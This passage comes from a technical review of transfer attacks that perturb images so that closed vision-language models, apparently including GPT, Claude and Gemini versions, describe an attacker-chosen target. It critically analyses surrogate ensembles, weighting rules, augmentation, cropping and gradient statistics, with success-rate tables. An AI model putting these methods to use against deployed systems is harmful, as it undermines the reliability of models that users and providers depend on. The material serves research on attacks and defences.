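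Similarity on an open encoder is still only a stand-in for success on a closed VLM. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran their attack with different surrogate sets on three commercial victims, which gave these ASRs in percent:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders, patch 14 | 91 | 5 | 81 |
| Two CLIP encoders, patch 14 | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| Two CLIP encoders, patch 16 | 96 | 16 | 91 |
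| Two CLIP encoders, patch 32 | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| Four CLIP encoders, patches 14, 16 and 32 | 99 | 67 | 97 |

These differences are far too large for sampling error, even with 100 pairs. With two surrogates, the ASR on Claude 3.7 ranged from 5 to 70 percent depending on the encoders. The pair that reached 70 percent was the worst on the other two victims. The set of four did no better than the best pair on Claude 3.7 and only slightly better than the best pairs on GPT-4o and Gemini. Its advantage is that the same image works on all three victims, which an attacker needs when the victim's encoder is unknown.

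Claude 3.7 may have an encoder that treats images more like a patch-32 CLIP does, but nobody outside the company can check, and the provider may also resize the picture first. We also can't tell from the pattern which of the other surrogates are best. Zhao and colleagues tried six sets of four, all containing the same two patch-32 encoders, and the ASR on Claude 3.7 ranged only from 59 to 73 percent. With 100 pairs, chance alone would produce about that much spread if all six sets were equally good.

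Zhao and colleagues selected their surrogates using the victim models' answers, which an attacker in the strict transfer setting never sees. But their main comparison uses newer models that played no part in the selection, so it is a fairer test of the chosen surrogates.

Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family, DINOv2 and the small open VLM InternVL3-1B, raised the ASR further on the newer models. M-Attack-V2's ASR rose from 60 to 73 percent on GPT-6 Astra, from 61 to 75 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76 to 83 percent on GPT-6 Luna. It also rose by one to four points on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it was already close to 100 percent.

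The two larger gains are of borderline statistical significance with samples of 100, and the gain on GPT-6 Luna is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same attack on that model. Still, the ASR rose on all six victims, so some improvement seems likely. The cause is less clear, because the ensemble also grew from four surrogates to six. In the earlier tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, replacing one of the four CLIP models with DINOv2 gave no consistent gain. InternVL3-1B may have contributed more, since its vision encoder comes from a VLM and might be closer to what the commercial victims use. However, Zhao and colleagues did not add the two models separately.

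MPCAttack is a rival attack that matches features from several kinds of models. When M-Attack-V2 used exactly the same surrogates, it scored 24 to 32 points higher than MPCAttack on the GPT-6 models. A good set of surrogates therefore does not make up for a weaker method of using them.

### How to weight them

Equal weights do not give the surrogates equal influence. In the example with two colour values, both surrogates had a weight of one half, but where they disagreed, the update followed the first because its gradient was larger. An attacker could correct for this or favour the surrogates that seem most useful. This is difficult because the attacker can observe progress only on the surrogates, and high similarity there can be a sign of overfitting.

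The IAU-FOA team propose weights that change during optimization. Their attack gives each surrogate a score for how closely the altered picture matches the target, then divides the current score by the previous one. If $q_j$ is this ratio for surrogate $j$ out of $m$, its weight is

$$w_j = m\,\frac{e^{q_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{q_i}}$$

The weights add up to $m$, as they would if each were 1. A surrogate whose score has just risen more than the others' gets a larger weight. Small changes in score have only a mild effect. With five surrogates, if one score rises by 10 percent and the other four don't change, the first surrogate's weight becomes about 1.08 and the others' about 0.98. Larger swings can occur because consecutive scores come from copies of the picture with different brightness and colour. Part of the ratio may then reflect how a surrogate responds to brightness rather than the attack's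 progress.

The IAU-FOA paper compares four weighting rules on six commercial victim models, using the same 100 pairs for each victim and keeping everything else unchanged. Equal weights gave an average ASR of 80.0 percent, random weights 81.7, weights proportional to the current score 83.2, and the dynamic weights 85.5. The dynamic rule was best or tied for best on every victim.

Whether these gaps exceed sampling error depends on how correlated the results are across victim models. If all 600 answers per rule were independent, the 5.5-point gap between equal and dynamic weights would be about two and a half standard errors. If each image worked on either all six victims or none, the gap would be about one standard error. The actual figure is between these, though testing every rule on the same pairs should make the comparison somewhat more precise.

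The smaller gaps are even weaker evidence. Dynamic weighting beat score-proportional weighting by 14 answers out of 600, and seven of those came from GPT-5.4. Random weights, which contain no information about the surrogates, beat equal weights by 10 answers. This could be chance, or it could be that changing the mix of surrogates helps in itself, as Huang and colleagues' results with random selection suggest. If so, some of the benefit of dynamic weighting would come from the variation rather than the rule for setting the weights.

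The average similarity between the victims' descriptions and the target supports the same conclusion. Replacing dynamic weights with equal ones lowered the ASR by 5.5 points but the similarity by only 1.3, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. In the other ablations of IAU-FOA, the similarity fell by more than half as much as the ASR. A loss of 1.3 points is about what would result if 5.5 percent of the descriptions fell from just above the 0.5 threshold to just below it, for example from 0.6 to 0.4. Dynamic weighting may therefore have slightly improved some near misses without turning many clear failures into successes.

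X-Transfer and IAU-FOA use roughly opposite rules. X-Transfer gives more turns to encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled, while IAU-FOA gives more weight to those on which the attack has just made progress. In their own tests, X-Transfer beat random choice by 2.3 points and IAU-FOA by 3.8. The tasks differ, so both rules could be right, but a simpler explanation is that the exact rule matters little once the ensemble is varied enough. No weighting rule in these tests had nearly as large an effect as choosing different encoders did against Claude 3.7.

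### Searching for flat optima

Before crop matching became common, some researchers tried to improve ensembles by changing the kind of solution the optimizer looks for. Li and colleagues describe CWA, an ensemble attack published in 2024, as favouring flat optima, which are images that still fool the surrogates when changed slightly.

The reason is again overfitting. Suppose one adversarial image has a similarity of 0.9 to the target on the surrogates, but small changes to the image lower the similarity to 0.3. Another image has a similarity of only 0.8, but stays near 0.8 after the same changes. The second is more likely to transfer, because a victim model that responds slightly differently from the surrogates may treat either image as if it had been changed slightly.

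A successor, SSA-CWA, also varies the picture's frequency content, its mix of coarse and fine patterns, during optimization. It succeeded on 22 percent of images against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. When Li and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o, its ASR was 9 percent, compared with 95 percent for M-Attack, which gives its surrogates equal weights and doesn't look for flat optima. SSA-CWA is also slow, taking about 546 seconds per image in Zhao and colleagues' measurements, against 22 for M-Attack on the same graphics card. M-Attack's result shows that a search for flat optima was not needed for high transfer to GPT-4o. The gap in success does not prove that flatness is useless, however, because the two attacks also use different surrogates and vary the picture in different ways.

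## Varying the input during optimization

Even with a fixed set of surrogates, an attacker can vary the input pictures. At each step, the attack makes one or more altered copies of the current picture, for example shifted by a few pixels or slightly darker, and computes the gradient on these copies instead of on the picture itself. Researchers call this input diversity or input augmentation. The perturbation has to raise the similarity to the target on all the copies, so it can't depend on one exact layout of pixels.

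If $T$ is a random transformation, the attacker now looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\cos\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\, f(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expectation, the average over every transformation the attacker might draw. Attacks only approximate this average. Some average the gradient over a handful of transformed copies at each step, while others draw one new copy per step, so the averaging happens over many steps. The pixel budget limits the change to the original picture before any transformation, and the victim receives this altered picture, not a transformed copy.

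Averaging the gradient over shifted copies of a picture can cancel position-dependent quirks of the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's gradient alternates +1, −1, +1, −1 along a row of pixels because of their positions in the encoder's input, not because of anything in the picture. When the attack shifts the picture by one pixel, the pattern stays in place, so each pixel of the picture gets the opposite sign and the average over the original and shifted copies is zero. A positional pattern with broad stripes would mostly remain after averaging over a one-pixel shift. A gradient that follows the content moves with the picture, so averaging preserves it however fine it is.

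### The parallel with data augmentation

Input diversity in effect adds surrogates to the attack. Transforming a picture and then encoding it is itself a way of turning pictures into vectors, so each transformation gives the attacker a slightly different encoder. With three surrogates and five transformed copies of the picture, the attack in effect optimizes against fifteen encoders. The method resembles the random flipping, cropping or darkening of photographs that makes it harder for an image model to memorize its training data, except that in an attack the surrogates take the place of the training data.

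The comparison fails because these fifteen encoders share three sets of weights. If a surrogate misclassifies a certain texture as fur, it will probably do the same when the texture is darker or a little to the left. Because the errors are highly correlated, extra copies soon stop helping. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* illustrates this with a test of M-Attack-V2, which varies the input a great deal by averaging its gradient over several random crops. With three CLIP surrogates, it succeeded on 38 percent of images against GPT-5.4, 65 percent against Claude Opus 4.6 and 48 percent against Gemini 3 Flash. With only one of those surrogates, the rates were 7, 13 and 7 percent.

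An attacker also has nothing like a validation set. Someone training a classifier knows roughly what photographs it will have to handle, and can check on held-out ones whether an augmentation helped. An attacker has to guess how the victim's encoder differs from the surrogates and, in the strict transfer setting, can't test the guess. Darkening training photographs is justified because a cat is still a cat in a darker photograph, but that doesn't mean darkening a picture imitates a different encoder.

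### Transformations from image classification

Most of the transformations come from attacks on image classifiers. DI, from 2019, resizes the picture by a random amount and pads it with a blank border. In a vision transformer, this moves the content relative to the grid of squares, so a pattern that exactly filled one square now spans several.

SIM, from the same year, keeps every pixel in place and divides all colour values by 2, 4, 8 and so on to make darker and darker copies. The idea is that a classifier's loss hardly changes when a picture gets darker, so running the classifier on each copy can work like using another model with the same task.

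Admix (2021) adds a faint version of an unrelated photograph to each copy of the image but keeps the attacker's goal the same, so the perturbation has to work despite the added content. Like SIM, it also darkens the mixed copies.

SSA (2022) uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to represent an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It multiplies the strength of each wave by a random factor, adds a little noise and converts the result back into an image. Different models rely on different frequencies, and the random factors imitate these differences.

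SIA (2023) cuts the image into blocks and applies a different random change to each, such as a flip, a small shift or a change of brightness. The overall layout stays recognizable, but the copies vary more than they would if one change covered the whole image.

The most recent of these methods, VIA, is part of IAU-FOA, the attack from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It extends SIM in two ways: some copies are brighter than the original instead of darker, and each colour channel gets its own random factor. If $x_c$ is a pixel's value in channel $c$ (red, green or blue), the copy has the value

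$$T(x)_c = \beta_c \, s \, x_c$$

where $s$ is the brightness factor for the whole picture and $\beta_c$ is the factor for the channel. For example, with $s$ = 0.5 and channel factors of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, a pixel with the values (120, 80, 40) becomes (72, 40, 16), which is darker and redder. The perturbation shrinks or grows by the same factors as the picture.

The IAU-FOA paper justifies VIA by ordinary differences in exposure and white balance, and by the processing that commercial systems may apply before they encode a picture. Robustness to such processing probably doesn't explain much of the effect, because the darkest and brightest copies go far beyond what a service would plausibly do to an uploaded photograph. The published formula also has no upper limit, so a brightened copy can contain colour values that no ordinary image file could hold. It seems more likely that VIA helps for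 the same reason as SIM, by making each surrogate respond a little differently to each copy.

### VIA against the older methods

The IAU-FOA paper compares all six methods within its own attack on six commercial victim models, using 100 image pairs for each. Without augmentation, the average ASR was 67.5 percent. Admix raised it to 81.8 percent and VIA to 85.5 percent, while DI, SIM, SSA and SIA all scored lower than Admix. The average similarity between the victims' descriptions and the target also rose, from 55.1 to 63.4 with Admix and to 65.9 with VIA, so the higher ASR did not come only from a few borderline cases crossing the success threshold.

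The gain from VIA varied a lot between victims:

| Victim | ASR without augmentation (%) | ASR with VIA (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 85 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | 81 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 81 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63 | 89 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79 | 92 | 13 |

The gains tend to be smaller where the attack already did well, partly because there was less room for improvement. But VIA also removed a smaller share of the attack's failures on Gemini 3.5 Flash (about a third) than on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 70 percent). So the benefit seems to depend on the victim model, although the reason isn't clear.

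SIM, Admix, SSA, SIA and VIA each used five copies per step, so the comparison among them is fair in computation. The run without augmentation presumably used one. Five identical copies would give the same gradient five times, so the extra computation alone can't explain the gain, unless the attack also cropped each copy differently.

An average gain of 18 points is too large for chance, even if each image tended to work on either all victims or none. VIA's lead over Admix, however, is only 22 successes among 600 answers, which would be less than two standard errors even if all the answers were independent. The IAU-FOA team also ran the full attack for longer. With a third more steps, the ASR fell on all six victims, from 85.5 to 82.5 percent on average, and with still more steps it rose to 84.5. The dip has no obvious cause, so a difference of three points may well be noise in this test,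 and VIA's lead is hardly larger than that.

The comparison may also have favored VIA. The IAU-FOA team chose the attack's other settings, such as the weight given to local features, by their results with VIA switched on, and then tested Admix with those same settings. On this evidence, varying the input helps IAU-FOA a great deal, but it makes little difference which of the two best methods is used.

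Augmentation can also affect comparisons between whole attacks. Without VIA, IAU-FOA scored 67.5 percent, slightly below MPCAttack's 69.0 percent on 100 pairs. All of IAU-FOA's lead on this small set may therefore come from VIA, which MPCAttack could also use. The paper doesn't report testing that combination.

### Why colour changes did poorly in M-Attack

The M-Attack results seem to contradict these. Li and colleagues tested several standard augmentations, including colour jitter, which randomly changes a picture's brightness and colours. They report a significantly lower ASR for colour jitter than for random cropping, and group it with matching whole images, which failed for most pairs. Yet IAU-FOA gained 18 points from a very similar change.

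The two teams removed different parts of their attacks. Li and colleagues replaced the crop with colour jitter, so every copy contained the whole picture and their attack went back to matching whole images, with varying colours. In its comparison, the IAU-FOA team removed only the colour changes, leaving an attack that still matched groups of patch tokens between the two pictures. Both results make sense if colour changes can't replace local matching but do help an attack that already has it.

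It is less certain which part of IAU-FOA did the local matching. The paper leaves spatial preprocessing out of its formulas and doesn't say whether random cropping stayed on in the run without augmentation. The two tests also differ in other ways. M-Attack uses one crop per step, so the colour jitter test probably had one copy per step rather than five. The jitter may also have been much milder than VIA's changes in brightness. M-Attack had three surrogates and IAU-FOA had five, and the victim models were a generation or more apart. Perhaps a mild, single-copy version of VIA would have done poorly in IAU-FOA as well.

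The two teams' explanations conflict more than their results do. Li and colleagues think that a transformation helps when it changes which part of the picture a copy contains. Rotating and shifting, which both push some of the picture out of the frame, did reasonably well in their test. The IAU-FOA team instead think VIA helps because it varies brightness and colour while leaving the spatial content in place. Both could be right if an attack gains most from the kind of variation it doesn't have yet. An attack that already varies position through cropping or patch matching would then gain little from another spatial change such as DI's, but more from a change in brightness. Running a single attack with cropping alone, colour changes alone, both, and neither would test this.

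### Filtering the gradient by frequency

Averaging over shifted copies removes fine positional patterns from the gradient, as in the row of pixels. FRA-Attack, the method from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment*, weakens fine patterns directly. At each step, the attack takes the DCT of the gradient $g$, reduces the strength of the finer waves and converts the result back:

$$\tilde{g} = \mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\big((1-d)^p \cdot \mathrm{DCT}(g)\big)$$

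Here $d$ is a wave's position on a scale from 0 (completely uniform) to 1 (the finest pattern the image can hold), and $p$ controls how steeply the filter falls off. With $p$ = 2, a wave halfway along the scale keeps a quarter of its strength. SSA changes the picture's frequencies at random, whereas this filter acts on the gradient, stays the same at every step and needs no extra copies.

FRA-Attack cites earlier work that found a surrogate's quirks mainly in the high frequencies of its gradient. This fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that adversarial images transferred better from encoders with large patches to encoders with smaller patches than the reverse. The filter doesn't make the perturbation smooth, because the attack still keeps only the sign of each gradient value, which turns gradual changes into abrupt ones. A gradual fall-off worked better than a sharp cut-off, perhaps because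 some fine patterns are useful and a cut-off removes them completely.

FRA-Attack also applies the DCT to the patch tokens, but there it keeps the high frequencies. It treats an image's tokens as a sequence, selects the strongest high-frequency components and matches them to those of the target image. FRA-Attack argues that the low frequencies mostly repeat what the embedding already contains, while the high ones carry the details that identify the subject. This is compatible with suppressing high frequencies in the gradient, because those describe how the gradient varies from pixel to pixel, while the token frequencies describe how the encoder's output varies from patch to patch.

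However, frequency along the token sequence does not reliably show how fine a detail is in the picture. Suppose an encoder produces 196 tokens, in 14 rows of 14. A difference between the top and bottom halves appears as one change along the sequence. An equally coarse difference between the left and right halves appears as a change back and forth in every row, so its frequency is 28 times higher. Some of the components that FRA-Attack treats as fine detail may therefore describe coarse layout.

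The ablation gives these ASRs in percent, apparently with 1,000 pairs per victim:

| Variant | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FRA-Attack | 44.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0 | 72.7 | 53.1 |
| Without the DCT on patch tokens | 38.7 | 74.0 | 48.1 |

The filter added about five points on GPT-5.4 and four on Claude, both slightly more than two standard errors. On Gemini, it lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is small enough to be chance, though FRA-Attack describes the result as a marginal gain. The DCT on the patch tokens added three to six points on all three victims.

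Both contributions are small next to FRA-Attack's lead of 17 to 26 points on these victims over FOA-Attack, the method it builds on. Perhaps either component alone brings most of the benefit, so removing just one has little effect. A run without either component would show how much of the lead comes from frequencies, but the ablation doesn't include one.

Momentum also steadies the gradient by adding the gradients of earlier steps to the current one. For an attack that draws one new copy per step, this amounts to averaging over copies. Removing momentum from FRA-Attack lowered its average ASR on the same three victims from 60 to 38 percent. But in M-Attack, which uses one crop per step, momentum raised ASR from 78 to 91 percent on Gemini 2.0, left it about the same on GPT-4o and lowered it from 29 to 20 percent on Claude 3.5.

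### Starting with a coarse target

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack, which varies the target image instead of the altered one. In the first stage, the attack shrinks the target to a low resolution and enlarges it again, producing a mosaic of single-coloured blocks, and matches the altered image to this mosaic. The next stage uses smaller blocks, and the last uses the target at its original resolution.

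Starting with a coarse target is also meant to reduce overfitting. Wang and colleagues believe that a fully detailed target pulls the early steps toward fine features that only the surrogate responds to, and that the attack then has trouble moving away from them. A coarse target should establish the general content before the details are added.

Progressive resolution doesn't fit the expectation formula, because its stages follow a fixed order and the transformation applies to the other picture. PRAF-Attack also uses random crops, taken from M-Attack. The mosaic gives each block the colour of a single pixel, which removes texture but adds a regular grid of hard edges that an encoder may respond to. Wang and colleagues chose this method to avoid blur, and report that it gave the most stable optimization.

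In their ablation, with 100 pairs and five victims, the average ASR was 81.4 percent with progressive resolution and 77.6 percent without it. Removing it lowered ASR by 7 points on Claude 4.6, 6 on Gemini 3.1, 4 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1 each on GPT-5.4 and LLaVA-1.6-13B. The total difference is 19 answers out of 500, or about one and a half standard errors if all the answers were independent. Wang and colleagues also picked three stages after trying between one and five, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. However, the method helped on every victim and with every selection of encoder layers that they tried. A small benefit is plausible, but the data are consistent with a gain of either one point or six.

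The ablation also doesn't show that the order of the stages matters. Matching several versions of the target might help simply because the versions differ, just as using varied copies of the altered picture does. Using the same resolutions in random order would separate the effect of order from the effect of variety.

Progressive resolution adds almost no computation time. PRAF-Attack took 109 seconds per image, including its additional losses on the encoder's inner layers, compared with 105 for M-Attack on the same hardware. Averaging over five copies per step, as VIA and Admix do, requires about five times as many passes through every surrogate.

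## Matching random crops to the target image

Random cropping changes the input more than a small shift or a change of brightness does, because every copy leaves out part of the picture. M-Attack relies on this. At each step, it cuts a random rectangle out of the altered source image, enlarges it to the size the encoder expects and raises the similarity between this crop and the target. The next step uses a different rectangle. If $C$ stands for random cropping and resizing, the attack by Li and colleagues looks for

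$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{C,\,C'}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(C(x+\delta)),\, f_j(C'(x_{\mathrm{tar}}))\big)\right]$$

where $C'$ is either a separate random crop of the target image or leaves the target whole.

Like other changes to the input, cropping keeps the perturbation from relying on one fixed layout. It also requires the perturbation to make each large part of the picture resemble the target by itself, at varying sizes and positions. Li and colleagues give a more specific reason, that cropping adds finer semantic detail to local regions, but the method could work even if that isn't true.

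### Overlap and new area

M-Attack's crops should meet two conditions. If $a_i$ is the area that the crop at step $i$ covers and $|a_i|$ is its size, then for any two steps $i$ and $j$

$$a_i \cap a_j \neq \varnothing, \qquad |a_i \cup a_j| > |a_i| \ \text{ and } \ |a_i \cup a_j| > |a_j|$$

The crops must overlap, and each must contain some area the other lacks. Li and colleagues want overlap for consistency, so that different steps work on some of the same pixels and build up one coherent perturbation. They want new area for diversity, so that the attack doesn't keep refining a single view.

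The crops need to overlap, but they also need to differ. If the attack cut the picture into four separate quarters and used one per step, it would in effect optimize four small pictures, and nothing would make them work together when the victim model processes them side by side. Matching whole images gives complete overlap, but every "crop" is the same, so repeated steps add nothing new.

Crops that each cover more than half of the picture always overlap, but they don't always add new area, because a small crop can fall entirely inside a larger one. Random cropping therefore usually meets both conditions, but the attack doesn't enforce them. Li and colleagues also varied the crop size and found that very small crops transferred less well than larger ones. This fits the argument for overlap, but very small crops also contain little of the picture and get blurry when enlarged, so the test doesn't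 show that overlap is the cause.

Random crops also cover the centre of the picture more often than the edges. Suppose every crop is 70 percent as wide as the image. Its left edge can lie anywhere in the leftmost 30 percent, so every crop contains the middle of the picture. A point a tenth of the width from the left edge appears in only a third of the crops. If the crops are also 70 percent as high, a point that close to both the left and the top edge appears in only one crop in nine. The centre therefore gets many more updates than the corners, whatever the picture shows there. Li and colleagues describe M-Attack's perturbations as concentrated on crucial regions, but for photographs with a central subject, part of that concentration comes from the crops covering the centre more often.

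### The highest similarity and the lowest transfer

In M-Attack's experiments, matching whole images produced the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates, but the resulting images transferred worst. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues list "over-reliance on global similarity" among their findings about failed attacks.

Whole-image matching reached the highest similarity, as expected, because it optimizes the same function at every step, while random crops change the function slightly each time and force a compromise between them. Its poor transfer is harder to explain. If a higher similarity always meant that the image contained more of what encoders in general recognize as the target, the image with the highest score should also have transferred best to the victim model.

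Overfitting would explain it. Early in the optimization, the attack probably finds patterns that many encoders respond to. After that, the easiest way to raise the similarity score further may be to exploit how one surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels, and similarity gained that way doesn't carry over to the victim model.

An attacker therefore can't choose between methods by comparing their surrogate scores, and a defender can't use those scores to estimate the risk to a closed model. But the result compares different objectives, which lead to different kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't show that high similarity is itself harmful. Within one objective, a higher score may well go along with better transfer. M-Attack-V2 raises the similarity faster when it uses more crops per step, and it transfers better than its predecessor, M-Attack.

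Cropping and using several surrogates seem to work best together. Li and colleagues call the combined effect more than additive. This is plausible if an attack can overfit both to a surrogate's weights and to one view of the image, since either technique alone would still allow the other kind of overfitting.

### Cropping the source or the target

M-Attack can crop the source, the target or both. Li and colleagues found that cropping the source matters a great deal, while cropping the target makes little difference if the source is also cropped.

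The attack computes its gradient with respect to the source image's pixels and uses the target image only for an embedding to aim for. A new source crop therefore changes how the surrogate processes the perturbation. If the attack crops the target but always shows the surrogate the whole source, the perturbation stays in the same position on the encoder's patch grid at every step. The target embedding varies a little, but the optimizer can still exploit the fixed layout.

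Zhao and colleagues, a team that includes several of M-Attack's creators, later argued that strong target cropping both helps and hurts the attack. It provides several versions of the target to match, but a random crop may cut off the subject. If the target is a dog in a park, the attack may try to match the dog's head in one step and a patch of grass in the next. If the benefit and the harm are similar in size, that would explain why cropping the target made so little difference overall.

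### Nearly unrelated gradients

Li and colleagues required overlap so that successive steps would build on each other. Zhao and colleagues tested whether they do by measuring the cosine similarity between two crops' gradients on the pixels they share. In M-Attack, the similarity between consecutive steps was almost zero.

To separate the causes, they then kept the target fixed and varied only the source crop. They measured overlap as the area two crops share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two crops 180 pixels wide, with one shifted 20 pixels to the right, share 160 of 200 columns, an overlap of 0.8. When the overlap fell below 0.8, the similarity of the gradients averaged less than 0.1 over 200 runs. A shift of about a ninth of the crop's width was therefore enough to make the gradients nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated.

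Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the way vision transformers divide an image into a fixed grid of squares. Even a small shift changes which pixels each square contains. The attention layers then combine different vectors with different weights, which changes the gradient everywhere. The gradient also has sharp spikes at a few pixels, so two similar patterns of spikes have a similarity close to zero if they are offset by a few pixels.

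For comparison, they looked at the gradients of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with no such grid. Its gradient pattern stayed much the same when two crops overlapped strongly, while the transformer's changed dramatically. Both networks saw similar changes in content, so the result supports their explanation. However, the evidence compares the gradient maps of only two networks, which differ in more than how they divide the picture.

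Cropping the target adds to the problem because the target embedding then changes between steps. When both crops vary, the gradients at two steps can differ either because the surrogate encodes the source crops differently or because the target embeddings differ.

Wang and colleagues' PRAF-Attack starts with a coarse version of the target. They claim that a fully detailed target destabilizes the early steps, and they cite this analysis as support. But Zhao and colleagues varied the crops in this experiment, not the resolution of the target, so their measurements don't test that claim.

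### What inconsistent gradients cost

Gradients with a similarity of only 0.1 can still contain a useful signal. Suppose the gradient from each crop is the sum of a shared part μ, which is the average over all possible crops, and a part specific to that crop. If the specific parts of different crops are unrelated, a similarity of 0.1 between two gradients means that the shared part is about a third as long as the specific part. Over hundreds of steps, the shared part accumulates while the specific parts largely cancel. Inconsistent gradients therefore do not prevent transfer. M-Attack succeeded on most images against GPT-4o even though its consecutive gradients had almost no similarity.

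Inconsistent update directions make the attack less efficient. Suppose an attack takes 300 steps, each changing a colour value by a quarter of a level. If the direction flips at random, the value typically ends up about four levels from its start (0.25 × √300 ≈ 4.3). If the direction is consistent, the value reaches the limit of a 16-level budget after 64 steps. With steps of one full level, even random flips would typically move the value about 17 levels.

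The effect of step size on Gemini 3.8 Flash fits this calculation. M-Attack's ASR was 46 percent with quarter-level steps and 87 percent with full-level steps. M-Attack-V2 scored 90 and 95 percent, so it depended much less on step size. M-Attack-V2's final images also use more of the budget, with the average colour value changed by about 10 levels, compared with 8 for M-Attack.

On GPT-6 Astra, however, larger steps did not close the gap between the two attacks. M-Attack stayed between 27 and 37 percent at every step size, while M-Attack-V2 scored 64 to 70 percent. So moving the pixels further is not enough against harder victim models, and the direction must matter too. The two attacks also use different surrogate models, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

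### Averaging over crops

M-Attack-V2 computes the gradient for several crops at every step and averages them, which Zhao and colleagues call Multi-Crop Alignment. In most of their tests, it uses ten crops. If $g_k$ is the gradient for crop $k$, the attack follows

$$\hat{g}_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = \mu + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \xi_k$$

where $\xi_k$ is the part specific to crop $k$. Averaging leaves μ unchanged and shrinks the rest. Zhao and colleagues give a bound on how much variance remains:

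$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}_K) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Here σ² is the average squared length of the crop-specific part, and ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts of two crops. The formula for averaging over surrogates with correlated errors has the same form.

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1, a single crop has a variance of 1. Ten crops lower the bound to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A hundred crops lower it to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, and no number of crops can bring it below 0.1. The first nine additional crops remove 81 percent of the original variance, while the next ninety remove only another 8 percent.

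Zhao and colleagues explain the term with ρ as what remains because the crops share a common direction. This seems to be a mistake, because that direction is μ, which the variance calculation has already subtracted. If the attack draws its crops independently for a given picture, their crop-specific parts have an average inner product of zero and the variance is exactly σ²/K. With σ² = 1, that would be 0.1 for ten crops and 0.01 for a hundred. The bound would still be true, but looser than necessary. Some variance can remain however many source crops are averaged if all crops in a step share something random, such as the same random view of the target.

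The measured gradients roughly fit this model. If single-crop gradients have a similarity of $c$, averages of $K$ independent crops should have a similarity of $Kc/(1+(K-1)c)$. A similarity of 0.025 would look almost like zero on a graph, but averaging ten crops would raise the similarity to 0.20. Zhao and colleagues measured about 0.2 for M-Attack-V2. Averaging could therefore explain the whole increase, although the steadier target in M-Attack-V2 may also have contributed.

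The bound doesn't include the victim model, so it can't prove that averaging improves transfer. It shows only that the average gets closer to μ, which depends entirely on the surrogates. Averaging over crops can remove quirks that depend on position, but quirks that a surrogate shows in every crop are part of μ and remain. This may be why M-Attack-V2 did so poorly with a single CLIP surrogate in the FRA-Attack team's tests.

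Whether more crops help therefore has to be tested. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, going from 5 to 40 crops raised the ASR from 62 to 70 percent on GPT-6 Astra and from 60 to 70 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol. Gains of 8 and 10 points from eight times as many crops are consistent with diminishing returns. But with 100 pairs, each gain is less than two standard errors, and GPT-6 Luna showed no consistent trend.

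The additional crops also make the methods' efficiency harder to compare. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500 on all six commercial victim models. But with ten crops per step, M-Attack-V2 computes gradients for 1,000 crops in 100 steps, twice as many as M-Attack computes in 500. Processing the crops together reduces the running time. With two crops per step, M-Attack-V2 took 24 seconds per image, compared with 22 for M-Attack.

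### Auxiliary target images

To keep the goal steady, M-Attack-V2 crops the target only slightly. It makes up for the lost variety with a few auxiliary images, which it takes from a large photo collection by choosing those whose CLIP embeddings are most similar to the target's. For a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee, these might be other photographs of dogs playing outdoors. Each source crop must then match the original target and, with less weight, the auxiliary images:

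$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[s\big(C_k(x+\delta),\, x_{\mathrm{tar}}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s\big(C_k(x+\delta),\, x_p\big)\right]$$

The function $s$ is the average similarity over the surrogates, $x_1$ to $x_P$ are the auxiliary images, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets their combined weight. The formula leaves out the mild random changes to the target and the auxiliary images.

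The photographs all show the dog but differ in background, pose and lighting, so a perturbation that matches all of them should depend less on accidental features of one picture. Strong cropping also varies the target, but some crops no longer show the dog.

Zhao and colleagues support this with another bound. Suppose a surrogate's embedding changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the pixels. If strong cropping changes the target's pixels by $\alpha$ on average, the target's embedding moves by at most $L\alpha$ on average. The alternative is to make a mild change of size $\tilde{\alpha}$ to an auxiliary image whose embedding is up to a distance $d$ from the target's. The resulting embedding is then at most $L\tilde{\alpha} + d$ from the target's. The second bound is smaller when $d$ is small enough.

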